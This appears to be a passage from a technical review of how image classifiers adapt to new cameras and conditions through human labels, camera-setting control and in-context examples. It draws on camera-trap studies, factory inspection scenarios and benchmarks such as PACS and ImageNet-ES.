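Comparisons with other published methods are even harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues gave Tent human labels for randomly chosen pictures from Tiny-ImageNet-C, and it reached 12.7% accuracy as the pictures arrived. Their own system reached 32.0% with random selection and 34.8% with careful selection. Most of its advantage over Tent therefore comes from other differences between the systems rather than from the choice of pictures to label.

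The scores for rival methods also change from one paper to the next. Shi and colleagues report that CPATTA was about nine points more accurate than SimATTA on PACS while the pictures were arriving. But SimATTA scored 49% on cartoons in their rerun, against 71% in Gui and colleagues' own test. With Gui and colleagues' figures for SimATTA, the two methods tie at an average of 74% across the three styles. On VLCS, SimATTA's original average of 67% is higher than CPATTA's 64%. Details such as batch size may differ between the two papers, so this doesn't show that SimATTA is better, but CPATTA's lead clearly depends on which SimATTA results are used.

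Huzaifa and colleagues compared WISE-ATTA's rule for when to request labels with requesting them at random or evenly spaced times. With one label for every two batches, the rule lowered the error rate on ImageNet-C by 0.7 points in the continuous stream and by 1.3 to 1.5 points with fresh starts. Their main comparisons don't include choosing a picture at random within the batch.

CPATTA's results also suggest how much detail a person's answer needs. The classifier was wrong about roughly 66% of the pictures it sent to a person on PACS, and about 90% on Tiny-ImageNet-C. A right-or-wrong answer would therefore usually have been "wrong", leaving six possible classes on PACS and 199 on Tiny-ImageNet-C. This kind of feedback would suit a factory classifier with only two labels much better, because "wrong" would identify the correct label.

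### One labelled batch and ordinary fine-tuning

A simpler option is for a factory's inspectors to label 300 random photographs in the first few days and for its engineers to fine-tune the classifier on them once. Of these experiments, Gui and colleagues' comparison with 300 random labels comes closest to testing this, because the labels came from a complete set of target pictures instead of a stream. SimATTA's advantage there was the two or three points already mentioned. It also kept more accuracy on the source pictures (99% against 96% on PACS), but that matters little once the old camera is gone.

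The main comparisons for EATTA, CPATTA and WISE-ATTA leave out this option, which is a serious gap because some of their own results suggest it would do well. WISE-ATTA used more of its labels early in the stream. With one label for every five batches, Huzaifa and colleagues also tried updating the network only on the labelled batches. The average error rate on two collections rose from 55.7% to 55.8%, so updating on the unlabelled batches had contributed almost nothing.

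In the retinal scanner example described earlier, one round of labelling and retraining repaired the system after a real change of device. De Fauw and colleagues didn't need an algorithm to choose the scans one at a time, but they didn't test whether using one could have worked with fewer than their 152 scans.

Another advantage of labelling randomly chosen pictures is that the labels can be used to measure accuracy, unlike labels from a system that looks for mistakes. On PACS, CPATTA's classifier was right about only a third of the pictures that people labelled, although its accuracy on the whole stream was 75%. A factory that relied entirely on labels from such a system would still need a random sample to find out whether the adaptation had worked.

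The factory may not need new answers if it can photograph already inspected parts again and reuse their labels. There is more reason to keep asking questions when the pictures keep changing, for example because a lens slowly slips out of focus. The continuous stream in the ImageNet-C tests is closer to that situation, and labels helped there.

### How far the results apply to a new camera

None of these experiments replaced a camera and photographed the same objects again. PACS tests whether a network trained on photographs can recognise a sketch of a dog, a far greater change than a new lens or sensor. ImageNet-C imitates some camera faults, but so severely that the unadapted network misclassified 82% of pictures. A factory whose classifier has dropped from 98% to 90% accuracy has much less to gain, and a poorly chosen update could more easily reduce accuracy further.

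VLCS comes closest to a camera change, because all its pictures are photographs. But its collections also differ in scenes, framing and kinds of object, so we can't use the large gains on it to estimate how many labels a change of hardware requires. Gui and colleagues found that grouping the candidates by similarity helped less on VLCS than on PACS, because the differences between the collections were less severe. For most camera changes, labelling uncertain pictures might therefore work about as well as SimATTA's more elaborate procedure.

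The stored labels are also correct and available at once, whereas an inspector can be wrong or slow. Wang and Ding's results give a rough idea of how much wrong answers increase error. When a larger network supplied the labels instead of the stored ones, EATTA's error rate in the continuous stream rose from 53.8% to 58.0%, higher than ETA's with no labels.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide for a factory with rare defects. If 4% of parts are cracked, 300 random photographs will contain about 12 cracked parts, and perhaps none with the least common type of crack. A system that finds more cracked parts could be far more useful than its benchmark gain of two or three points suggests. That would be the best reason to choose photographs carefully, but SimATTA would still miss any cracked part that the classifier confidently classifies as sound.

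## Has interactive learning worked in systems in use?

Ecologists already use classifiers that leave difficult photographs to people, and labels from a camera's own location can make a classifier much more accurate there. There is less evidence that the classifier needs to choose which photographs people label. None of the studies below replaced a camera and then measured how well people's labels restored the classifier's accuracy.

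Wildlife cameras are still a useful test because each newly placed camera brings a new background, new light and sometimes new hardware. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites an experiment by Stefan Schneider and others on photographs from Canadian parks. Their best network was right 95.6% of the time at the locations it had trained on and 68.7% at new ones.

### How people and models share the work

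A survey with about 80 cameras can take millions of photographs a year. Miao, Liu and colleagues estimate in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) that one expert would need about 200 working days to label a million of them. Many projects therefore start with a detector, a program that sets empty pictures aside and finds the animals in the rest without naming their species. A classifier then names the species in each cropped picture, and people check some of its answers.

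*Deployable CV*, a set of lecture slides by Beery, He and colleagues (2024), describes the usual way to decide which of a classifier's answers people should check. If the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, a person identifies the animal. Raising the threshold reduces errors but gives people more work.

### A saving of more than 99%

The best-known figure for active learning with wildlife cameras comes from Norouzzadeh, Morris and colleagues (2019), in *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting*. Their system works like this:

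1. A detector crops every animal that it finds with at least 90% confidence.
2. A network trained on a different wildlife collection turns each crop into 256 numbers.
3. A person labels 1,000 random crops, and a small classifier trains on them.
4. The system selects 100 more crops for labelling and retrains the classifier, then repeats this step.
5. After every 2,000 labels, the network from step 2 also trains on all the labels so far.

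The best selection rule, k-Center, spreads the labelled crops out so that every unlabelled crop is similar to a labelled one.

Norouzzadeh and colleagues tested the system on Snapshot Serengeti, an archive of 3.2 million photographs that volunteers had already labelled. After about 14,100 labels, it matched the 90.9% accuracy of an earlier model trained on the whole archive. That is 0.44% as many labels, so they reported a reduction of over 99.5% in the labelling needed.

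That figure compares the system with labelling every picture, not with labelling random ones. The team also tested random selection, and every other selection rule did better than it, but they ran each experiment only once. Other parts of the system also made a large difference. With the same selection rule and 25,000 labels, accuracy was 91.4% or 85.2%, depending on how the team had trained the network in step 2.

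A huge archive also makes large savings easy. About three-quarters of the Serengeti photographs are empty, and many of the rest are near-copies taken seconds apart. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review of 164 studies, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) warn that a saving above 99% may reflect this repetition as much as the selection rule. Across seven studies that did include a random baseline, the average reported saving was 64%.

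The count of 14,100 also leaves out the detector's errors and the labels needed to measure accuracy. The detector marked 16% of the photographs that contained animals as empty, so the species classifier never received them. The team could measure accuracy without new labels because the archive already had them, but a new project would need roughly 1,000 more, on randomly chosen pictures, to measure an accuracy of 91% to within two points.

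### Checking only the uncertain pictures

Miao and colleagues used 630,544 photographs from 60 cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. They trained a ResNet-50 on 26 categories, mostly species, and then gave it a second group of pictures with 15 additional categories. People labelled the pictures that the network classified with low confidence, and they used the network's own labels for the rest.

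The measure of doubt uses the network's raw scores, the numbers it computes before converting them into probabilities. For raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the measure, called energy, is

E = −log Σₖ e^(zₖ)

and a higher value means more doubt. With two labels, raw scores of 10 and 5 give the first label a probability of 99.3%. Scores of 2 and −3 give it the same probability, because only the difference between them counts. But the energy is −10 in the first case and −2 in the second, so the system treats the second picture as more doubtful. This helps with an unfamiliar animal that fits none of the labels well.

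The energy measure flagged 90% of pictures from 14 categories outside the network's labels, compared with 59% for ordinary confidence. However, Miao and colleagues had used other pictures from those 14 categories to tune the network to make less confident predictions on them. The energy measure flagged only 76% of pictures from the 15 categories that were new in the second group.

People had to label 21.3% of the second group. After retraining, the network's accuracy averaged 77.2% over 41 categories. Ordinary retraining with human labels for every picture reached 75.8%, so labelling fewer pictures didn't reduce accuracy. But the new system also used training techniques designed for rare species, and the main comparison didn't include labelling a random 21.3%. Miao and colleagues also report 69.2% for a reduced version of the system, but they describe it inconsistently, once as lacking the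 human labels and once as lacking two of the training techniques. We therefore can't tell how much the human labels contributed.

The system then processed 623,333 new, unlabelled photographs from the same sites and again left 21.3% of them, about 133,000, for people to label. At 200 days per million photographs, that is 27 days of work instead of 125, although doubtful pictures probably take longer than average.

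Two experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen predictions that the system had accepted without review, and 88.6% were right. If that rate holds for all the accepted pictures, about 56,000 have the wrong label. The system flagged 20 of 24 new pictures of African wild dogs and four of five new pictures of leopards, two species that the network had never been trained on.

The team describes retraining on these new photographs as a future step. The field test therefore shows that the system could pass doubtful photographs to people, but the evidence that it learned from their answers comes from the older, labelled photographs.

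### Adapting to one camera, month by month

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, examined 546 cameras from 17 collections. Each camera had stayed in one place for at least six months and taken more than 1,000 pictures. The team divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days. A model could train on all the labelled pictures up to a given period and was tested on pictures from the next one.

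BioCLIP 2 is a pretrained model that can name over 800,000 species. When given a list of the species at each camera, but no other adaptation, it had an accuracy above 90% on 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% on another 162. Accuracy here is an average over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

For 20 cameras, the team compared the unadapted model with versions retrained in two ways. The table groups the cameras by the unadapted model's accuracy.

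| Unadapted accuracy | Cameras | Unadapted | Ordinary retraining | Improved retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 84% | 6 | 90.1% | 58.7% | 88.0% |
| 73% to 82% | 6 | 78.0% | 51.1% | 79.7% |
| 55% to 71% | 8 | 63.6% | 50.7% | 79.7% |

Ordinary retraining lowered accuracy on all 20 cameras, even though every label was correct and came from the right place. Improved retraining raised accuracy on 15. It helped most where the unadapted model was weakest, adding between 6 and 27 points on the eight cameras in the bottom row. It lowered accuracy on four of the six cameras in the top row.

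One reason for the losses is that a few species dominate each camera's pictures. On average, the two most common species made up about 71% of them. The two most common had about 4,500 pictures combined, while the two rarest had about 49. A model trained on such a mixture learns to favour the common species.

The mix of species also changes from month to month, along with the vegetation and light. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in the mix by adding up how much each species' share rises or falls. If zebras go from 80% to 30% of the pictures and wildebeest go from 20% to 70%, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, out of a maximum of 2. A model that has learned to expect zebras will then make more mistakes.

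However, changes over time can't explain all the losses. Even when the team trained on labelled pictures from every period, including the ones used for testing, ordinary retraining did worse than no adaptation on 214 of the 546 cameras.

The improved method changes only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, and leaves the original model as it was. It also changes the loss to compensate for rare species. If nₖ is the number of training pictures of species k, the probability used in training is

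pₖ = nₖ e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ nⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose there are 90 pictures of zebras and 10 of leopards, and the model gives both labels the same raw score for a picture of a leopard. The usual formula gives "leopard" a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The new formula gives it a probability of 10/100 = 0.1 and a loss of 2.30, so training pushes the leopard score up harder. In use, the model ignores the counts and picks the label with the higher score.

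LoRA and the new loss raised scores much only when combined. In a test on 20 cameras with training pictures from every period, ordinary retraining scored 85.9%, LoRA alone 86.0%, the new loss alone 85.1%, and the two together 90.3%. With both, retraining did harm on 72 cameras, down from 214. In the six worst of these cases, the training and test pictures differed sharply. For example, most training pictures were taken by day and most test pictures at night. Another 16 cameras had many blurred, noisy or badly exposed pictures.

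Local labels helped most when the model had no list of likely species. On ten cameras, the team made the model choose from 1,096 labels. Its accuracy was 37.8% without adaptation and 76.7% with improved retraining.

But retraining can make a model worse at recognising rare animals. The main tests left out species with fewer than ten pictures in a period. In those tests, on the same ten cameras, a model trained on labels from every period did best, scoring 88.3% compared with 82.5% without adaptation. When the team added the rare species, the same model scored 66.8%, compared with 73.1% without adaptation.

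Jeon and colleagues also tested whether a program could predict, before anyone labelled a new period's pictures, whether retraining on them would help. They used equal numbers of periods in which retraining helped and periods in which it did harm. One program used the model's confidence and another used how unusual the new pictures looked. Both were right only 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance. Retraining raised accuracy from 64.6% to 89.6% in the periods when it helped, and lowered it from 86.2% to 65.3% in the others.

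### Asking strangers about their photographs

In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (2022), Krishna, Lee and colleagues deployed a system on Instagram for eight months. It posted questions under people's photographs, such as "What type of dessert is that in the picture?", and trained on the replies.

People on social media don't have to answer, so the system learned to choose questions by combining two rewards:

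R = α × (chance of a useful reply) + (1 − α) × (the model's uncertainty about the answer)

Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) gives an example of how a question's wording can affect the replies it gets. "What type of animal is that?" may get a joke or no reply, while "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get a correction such as "No, that's a deer."

The system posted about 236,000 questions and received about 70,000 replies. Its accuracy on a separate set of 50,104 questions about photographs rose from 18.1% to 39.4%. A version that chose questions only by its own uncertainty, as active learning usually does, posted about 275,000 questions but received only 30,000 replies, because its questions were longer and harder. Its accuracy reached 31.4%. For the same number of replies, the two versions improved about equally, so the first version's higher accuracy came from getting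 more replies.

A version that chose questions only by how likely they were to get a reply got the most answers but learned little from them. It kept asking easy questions, such as what colour a shirt was.

Krishna and colleagues also trained the model on the same number of labels from existing datasets. Accuracy on the Instagram test rose from 11.2% to 17.5%, a gain of 6 points instead of 21. The starting accuracies differ, but the gap between the gains suggests that much of the benefit came from labels that matched the photographs and questions in the test.

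The experiment taught the model to recognise new things and didn't involve a change of camera. A factory pays its inspectors to answer, so it has less need to make questions appealing. The experiment also took more human effort than the 70,000 replies, because paid workers checked every question before the system posted it.

### Local labels or chosen questions?

Jeon and colleagues' models trained on every available label from past periods, so their gains came from local data, not from choosing which examples to label. The same is true of the retinal system described earlier, which people repaired by labelling new scans after a real change of device. The most direct evidence for the factory would be records of inspectors, doctors or farm workers correcting a classifier after an equipment change, provided they included a comparison with labelling randomly chosen examples.

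Fergus shows why that comparison is necessary. He retrained DeepFaune, an open classifier for European wildlife, on 42,719 cropped pictures from the United Kingdom and tested it on 20,212 photographs from a separate volunteer project. The retrained model named the exact species, or correctly reported an empty picture, 88.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the latest version of DeepFaune.

Most of that gap comes from the list of labels. DeepFaune has a label for "squirrel" but not for "grey squirrel". When Fergus accepted such broader labels, DeepFaune scored 91.4% and the retrained model still scored 88.8%. Retraining on local labels let the classifier make distinctions that British users need, but did not make it better at recognising animals in general.

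Fergus then repeated the training with 10% of the pictures, chosen at random within each category. Counting broader answers as correct again, average accuracy over three runs was 88.7%, compared with 87.9% when training used all the pictures. If an active-learning system had selected those 4,270 pictures, its developers could have reported needing 90% fewer pictures, even though random selection worked just as well.

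Starting from a newer pretrained model improved accuracy more than using ten times as many labels did. The newer model raised accuracy to about 90% with either number of labels. It had no advantage on a smaller set of 1,850 photographs from contributors whose pictures weren't in the training data.

McEwen and colleagues' review suggests that selection often helps, especially when a system selects pictures that are both uncertain and different from one another. But most of the evidence comes from a few archives with stored labels. For example, *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025) reports that its selection rule beat standard ones, again on Snapshot Serengeti. Of the review's 66 studies on particular groups of animals, only 20 described a system in real use.

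The review also warns that labels chosen to suit one model may lose their advantage when engineers train a different model on them. A factory that expects to move to a newer pretrained model within a few years therefore has a reason to include some randomly chosen photographs among those it labels.

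## Can a model adapt without being retrained?

Retraining changes a classifier's parameters, but engineers can also leave the parameters alone and change the model's input. They can adjust the camera until its pictures suit the classifier, or switch to a model that takes both pictures and text and show it a few labelled pictures from the new camera.

### Choosing the exposure for the classifier

Automatic exposure aims for pictures that look good to people. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* proposes a method called Lens, which chooses settings for the classifier instead. For each scene, it works like this:

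1. The camera photographs the scene several times, with different settings each time.
2. The classifier labels every photograph.
3. Lens keeps the label from the photograph with the highest confidence.

If x_s is the photograph taken with setting s, and pₖ(x_s) is the probability the classifier gives to label k, the chosen setting is

s* = argmax over s of ( max over k of pₖ(x_s) )

For example, a classifier might label a murky photograph of a horse "donkey" with 68% confidence. If it labels a better-exposed one "horse" with 89% confidence, Lens keeps "horse".

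The full version of Lens uses 27 settings, combining three values each of light sensitivity, shutter time and aperture. The list is fixed in advance, so the classifier picks from the photographs but doesn't use one shot to choose the settings for the next. It also learns nothing it could use on the next scene. Niu and colleagues therefore list Lens among methods that adapt the input rather than the model.

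The team tested Lens on ImageNet-ES, the photographs of a screen described earlier, and on its successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses printed pictures. For the successor, they photographed 1,000 prints under each of six lighting arrangements, five times with automatic exposure and once with each of the 27 settings, for a total of 192,000 photographs. The table shows accuracy for four of the 12 models they tested.

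| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-ES, automatic | ImageNet-ES, Lens | Diverse, automatic | Diverse, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 million | 62.0% | 83.5% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |

EfficientNet-B3 with Lens did better than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h is about fifty times larger. OpenCLIP-h also improved with Lens and then did much better than EfficientNet-B3, so a larger model still helps when exposure is better.

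Lens also did far better than adapting the model to badly exposed photographs. A ResNet-18 scored 39.2% on ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure. Tent, which adapts the model by minimising entropy, lowered that to 32.0%, while Lens raised it to 73.8%.

A factory may not need to choose a new camera setting for every part. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, the best single setting averaged 58.3% accuracy over the 12 models, close to Lens's 59.8%. On ImageNet-ES, Lens led by much more, 85.6% to 73.4%. But that single setting was chosen to serve all the models and both collections, whereas a factory has one classifier and one lamp. In the earlier exposure tests, the best setting for ResNet-50 alone reached 80.1% on ImageNet-ES, slightly more than Lens achieved with that network.

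Researchers used the correct labels to find these fixed settings, and a factory could do the same with few labels. If an inspector labels 50 parts and an engineer photographs each one at all 27 settings, the 50 labels cover 1,350 photographs. The engineer can then keep the setting at which the classifier is most accurate and take only one photograph of each part from then on.

Taking several shots also takes time. All 27 took 2.41 seconds, while the 18 fastest took 0.16 seconds. With only those 18, ResNet-18's accuracy barely changed on ImageNet-ES (73.7%) but fell from 34.6% to 25.1% on the dimmer printed pictures. The slowest shutter setting is a quarter of a second, during which a belt moving at half a metre per second carries a part 12.5 centimetres, so the factory would have to stop each part or leave out the slow settings.

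### What the settings can't repair

If the new camera's sensor reaches its maximum reading at a brightness of 1, a shiny part with a brightness of 1.6 and a scratch on it with a brightness of 1.2 both give a reading of 1, and the scratch vanishes. Halving the exposure gives readings of 0.8 and 0.6, so the scratch reappears. Software can't restore that difference after the photograph is taken. *Measurement Plasticity* tested seven adaptation methods on photographs taken with automatic exposure. Adding artificial changes of brightness and colour to the adaptation process lowered the accuracy of all seven on ImageNet-ES.

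But a new camera changes more than exposure. The 27 settings don't add pixels to a coarse sensor or replace the new camera's demosaicing and sharpening. Lens suggests controlling the zoom as well, but its experiments didn't test that or a switch between cameras. The paper argues that its method works with any camera, but acknowledges that performance may vary with the hardware.

Lens also depends on confidence, which can be high for a wrong answer. For example, the classifier might label a cracked part "defective" in 26 of 27 photographs, each with 80% confidence. In the last photograph, overexposure hides the crack, and the classifier labels the part "sound" with 95% confidence. Lens goes with the most confident answer and passes the part. Taking more photographs can make this error more likely, since one confident mistake is enough to cause it.

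The results suggest that this happens fairly often. Averaged over the 12 models, at least one of the 27 photographs led to the right label for 95.4% of scenes in ImageNet-ES and 77.3% in ImageNet-ES Diverse. The photograph Lens chose led to the right label for 85.6% and 59.8%. So in about one scene in ten in ImageNet-ES and one in six in ImageNet-ES Diverse, Lens chose a photograph that the classifier mislabelled when another would have been labelled correctly. A few of those correct labels were probably lucky guesses.

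*Measurement Plasticity* tries to avoid such mistakes by choosing photographs that resemble the source. It keeps the five photographs whose features in the model's first three layers have the mean and variance closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It then makes 64 cropped or mirrored versions of each, keeps the 3% with the lowest entropy, and takes a majority vote. With the same version of CLIP, accuracy was 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, compared with 84.4% and 64.7% for Lens. Most of that gain seems to come from the voting, because a vote without choosing among the 27 photographs reached 87.3% and 66.4%.

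### Showing the model labelled examples

Many current models accept a prompt that mixes pictures and text. An engineer can put a few labelled pictures from the new camera in the prompt, followed by the picture to classify. This is in-context learning. *Instruction Distillation* (2026) describes it formally. For K labelled examples E = (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K) and a new picture x, the model's answer is

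ŷ = argmax over c of p(c | E, x)

where c ranges over the possible labels. The parameters that determine p stay fixed. The model processes the examples and the new picture together, so the examples can change the probabilities it computes for that picture.

Labelled examples in the prompt could distinguish the two hypothetical factories described earlier, one where dark parts are defective and one where bright parts are. If the prompt included one dark part and one bright part, their labels would be swapped between the factories, so the same model could give different answers. The process is interactive only if the model's output helps determine which parts an inspector labels.

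Unlike Lens, this doesn't work with the factory's existing classifier, which accepts one picture and no examples. The factory would have to replace it with a model that accepts a prompt.

#### The first experiments

*How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) proposed using in-context examples instead of fine-tuning for models too large for most researchers to retrain. Without examples, GPT-4V scored 51.3% on Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, where guessing scores 50%.

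Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, tested Google's Gemini on slides from one hospital with examples from the other four. The results depended heavily on which examples they chose:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on Camelyon17 |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| One, chosen at random | 53.9% |
| One, the most similar according to CLIP | 59.9% |
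| One, the most similar according to a retrained version of CLIP | 62.8% |
| Seven, chosen by the retrained version | about 88% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because Zhou and colleagues had trained that version of CLIP on labelled slides to tell tumours from healthy tissue. Most of the seven examples it chose probably had the correct label for the new image, so Gemini could have copied the majority. CLIP fine-tuned on labelled slides from the same hospitals did almost as well without Gemini, scoring 32.4 points higher than Gemini without examples.

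Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, investigated why such models fail on specialised pictures. More detailed label descriptions gave little consistent benefit. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's features did much better than GPT-4V or Gemini, which suggests that the features contained the useful information. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models mainly lacked a reliable link between visual features and labels, which examples can supply. Examples from somewhat different conditions still helped, but accuracy could fall when the examples had a different mix of labels or a misleading correlation. The earlier warning about combining old-camera pictures of cracked parts with new-camera pictures of sound ones therefore applies to prompts too.

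Some evidence also suggests that models may copy from examples without learning the task. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures. When the examples came from a different collection than the question, adding more examples often failed to help or lowered accuracy, and some models repeated answers from the prompt. This is a reason to use examples from the new camera, although the collections differed in their questions as well as their pictures.

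#### Results from 2026

Newer models often make better use of examples in the prompt. *QCalEval* (2026) tests models on plots used to calibrate quantum computers. Going from no examples to five raised Gemini's score from 44 to 85 and raised the score of Gemma-4-31B, a downloadable model, from 49 to 82. Some other downloadable models got worse when given several example pictures. In *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026), ten examples similar to the picture being classified helped substantially, while random ones helped only modestly.

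When a model is given example pictures, their labels matter too. *TwinICL* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 an explicit description of each task and then added 16 unlabelled example pictures, which lowered its accuracy. Adding the labels raised accuracy on all five tasks. The unlabelled pictures did not lower the average accuracy of a second model, Qwen3.5.

Learning a complicated procedure from pictures is harder. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can work out rules or procedures from visual material and apply them to new cases. The best model tested, a version of GPT-5.4 that reasons at length, completed 26.5% of the tasks. Sorting parts into two groups is much simpler, and newer models may do better on both.

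*Beyond CLIP* (Megahed and Chen, 2026) comes closest to the factory's problem. Megahed and Chen tested two models, Jev and Clef-Flash, that give probabilities for a list of answers instead of writing text. Each prompt contained two sound and two defective examples and a description of each class. They compared both with CLIP, which labels a picture by its similarity to the examples.

| Inspection task | Jev, 2 examples per class | Clef-Flash, 2 per class | CLIP, 2 per class | CLIP, 50 per class |
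|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal pans | 100% | 88.5% | 74.4% | 64.1% (10 per class) |
| 3D printing | 75.0% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 71.5% |
| Textiles | 96.5% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 97.5% |
| Pipe staples in cars | 94.0% | 99.0% | 67.0% | 57.0% |
| Metal microstructure | 90.2% | 86.7% | 84.2% | 93.3% |

CLIP's accuracy on pans was 91.0% before its probabilities were adjusted. It fell to 64.1% because the adjustment, based on very few pictures, was poor. Two examples per class clearly improved Jev on four of the five tasks and Clef-Flash on three, compared with no examples.

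The count of "two examples" leaves out most of the labels Megahed and Chen used. For every task except the pans, they used another 48 labelled pictures per class to improve the descriptions. An AI agent rewrote the text, checked how well the model then ranked the pictures, and tried again. For 3D printing, "at least one visible manufacturing defect" became a description of stringy strands, gaps and bulging plastic. The rewriting raised accuracy in six of eight cases, including by 53 points for Clef-Flash on the pipe staples. Megahed and Chen used a further 17 to 25 pictures per class to adjust the probabilities. An inspector who can describe the defects well might make the 48 pictures per class unnecessary.

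Half of the test pictures showed defects, so the accuracy figures are hard to apply to a factory where defects are rare. On the 3D-printing task, Jev found 60% of the defective parts and passed 90% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 40 of every 1,000 parts were defective, it would miss 16 of them and reject 96 sound parts.

Megahed and Chen suggest that their method could be easy to adapt to new equipment or lighting because it needs so few examples. They didn't test this, and their pictures came from fairly stable conditions.

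### Comparison with fine-tuning

| | Camera control | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | None for Lens, some for choosing a fixed setting | From two to a few dozen, plus any used to improve the description | Often hundreds |
| Work before use | Choosing which settings to try | Writing the prompt | A training run |
| Extra work for each picture | More shots, unless the setting is fixed | Processing the examples again | None |
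| How to undo it | Restore the old settings | Remove the examples | Reload the old parameters |
| What persists | The chosen settings, if fixed | The examples, while they stay in the prompt | The new parameters |

Examples are quick to set up, but they have to be sent with every prompt. A factory that inspects 10,000 parts a day with four examples in each prompt sends the model 40,000 example pictures a day. Even so, at Megahed and Chen's prices, Jev would cost only $0.62 to $3.46 a day. It typically took 0.18 to 0.29 seconds per picture on four of the tasks, compared with about 0.01 seconds for CLIP. That would be fast enough for one part every few seconds but not for fifty parts a second.

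Because the parameters don't change, neither method can cause catastrophic forgetting. If an inspector mislabels an example, an engineer can correct the prompt in seconds, whereas a fine-tuned classifier may need another training run. A factory that uses both old and new cameras can keep a separate set of examples for each without storing two models.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning can be combined. In *Vision-Language In-Context Learning Driven Few-Shot Visual Inspection Model*, Ueno, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model once on a wide variety of product pictures from the web. They then gave it a single example with a written explanation for each new product, and it reached an F1 score of 0.950 on MVTec AD, a standard collection of inspection pictures. A factory could likewise give a model labelled examples from its new camera. It could reuse those examples when it moves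 to a newer model, which it can't do with fine-tuned parameters.

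## When does interactive learning fail, and what restricts its use?

Learning from people's answers can make a classifier worse, as retraining did on some of the wildlife cameras. This can happen when the answers are wrong or outdated, or when people are never asked about the classifier's worst mistakes. In medicine, regulators restrict how a classifier may change once it is in use.

### Mistakes that nobody checks

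If people label only the images that the classifier is uncertain about, they miss its confident mistakes. Similarly, if a factory's inspectors save time by checking only the parts that the classifier flags as defective, they miss the defective parts it passes.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 parts are defective. The classifier flags 30 parts, of which 20 are defective.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
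| Flagged | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 940 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Inspectors who check the flagged parts find that 20 of the 30 (67%) are defective. The classifier catches only 20 of the 50 defective parts, a detection rate of 40%, but nobody can calculate that rate without knowing about the 30 defective parts it missed. The missed parts also never become training examples of defects. Retraining on the checked parts might teach the classifier to stop flagging the 10 sound ones. Inspectors would then see the share of correct flags rise to 100%, but the classifier would still miss 60% of the defective parts.

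The remedy is to audit a random sample of the parts that the classifier did not flag. If inspectors check 200 of the 970 and find 6 defective, the rate is 3%, so about 29 of the 970 are probably defective. The estimated detection rate is then 20/(20 + 29) = 41%.

Six defects are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 24% and 65%. At 10,000 parts a day with the same proportions, auditing 200 unflagged parts a day for ten days would turn up about 62 defects and narrow the range to about 34% to 46%. A factory might skip this audit because inspectors have to check about 32 unflagged parts to find one defect, compared with 1.5 flagged parts.

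Engineers can also train on the audited parts, but they should weight each one by the number of unflagged parts it represents. If inspectors checked every flagged part and 200 of the 970 unflagged parts, each audited part should count 970/200 = 4.85 times.

### Biased and outdated answers

An inspector who sees the classifier's answer first may agree with it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that doctors' opinions are no longer reliable labels once the doctors have seen a prediction. To measure the model's influence, they suggest recording a doctor's opinion before and just after the doctor sees the prediction, for a random fraction of patients. A factory can more easily hide the classifier's answer from the inspector during audits.

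The choice of questions can also introduce bias, even if every answer is correct. Suppose engineers use m labelled pictures to decide whether to replace the old classifier with an updated one. Across all the factory's pictures, the updated classifier's accuracy is higher by Δ. But the system picked unusual pictures for labelling, which changes the apparent advantage by b. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, analyse this situation with a normal approximation, in which the chance of keeping the worse classifier is

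Φ( −√m × (Δ + b) / σ )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how much the comparison varies from picture to picture. The table uses Δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, which fits two classifiers that differ in correctness on a quarter of the pictures.

| Labels | Random pictures (b = 0) | Biased choice (b = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 62% |
| 400 | 21% | 88% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 99.9% |

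With random pictures, more labels make the right choice more likely. With the biased selection, they make the wrong choice almost certain.

Correct answers can also go out of date. If an inspector takes a day to reply, the classifier may have sorted another 10,000 parts by then, and the reply describes the previous day's conditions. Zhang and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this with a system that used past labels to choose between classifiers. They then changed which labels were correct, without changing the classifiers' predictions or how often each pattern of predictions occurred. The system gave the old labels so much weight that it stopped requesting new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. When they repeatedly reduced the weight of old labels by 10%, accuracy recovered to 68%.
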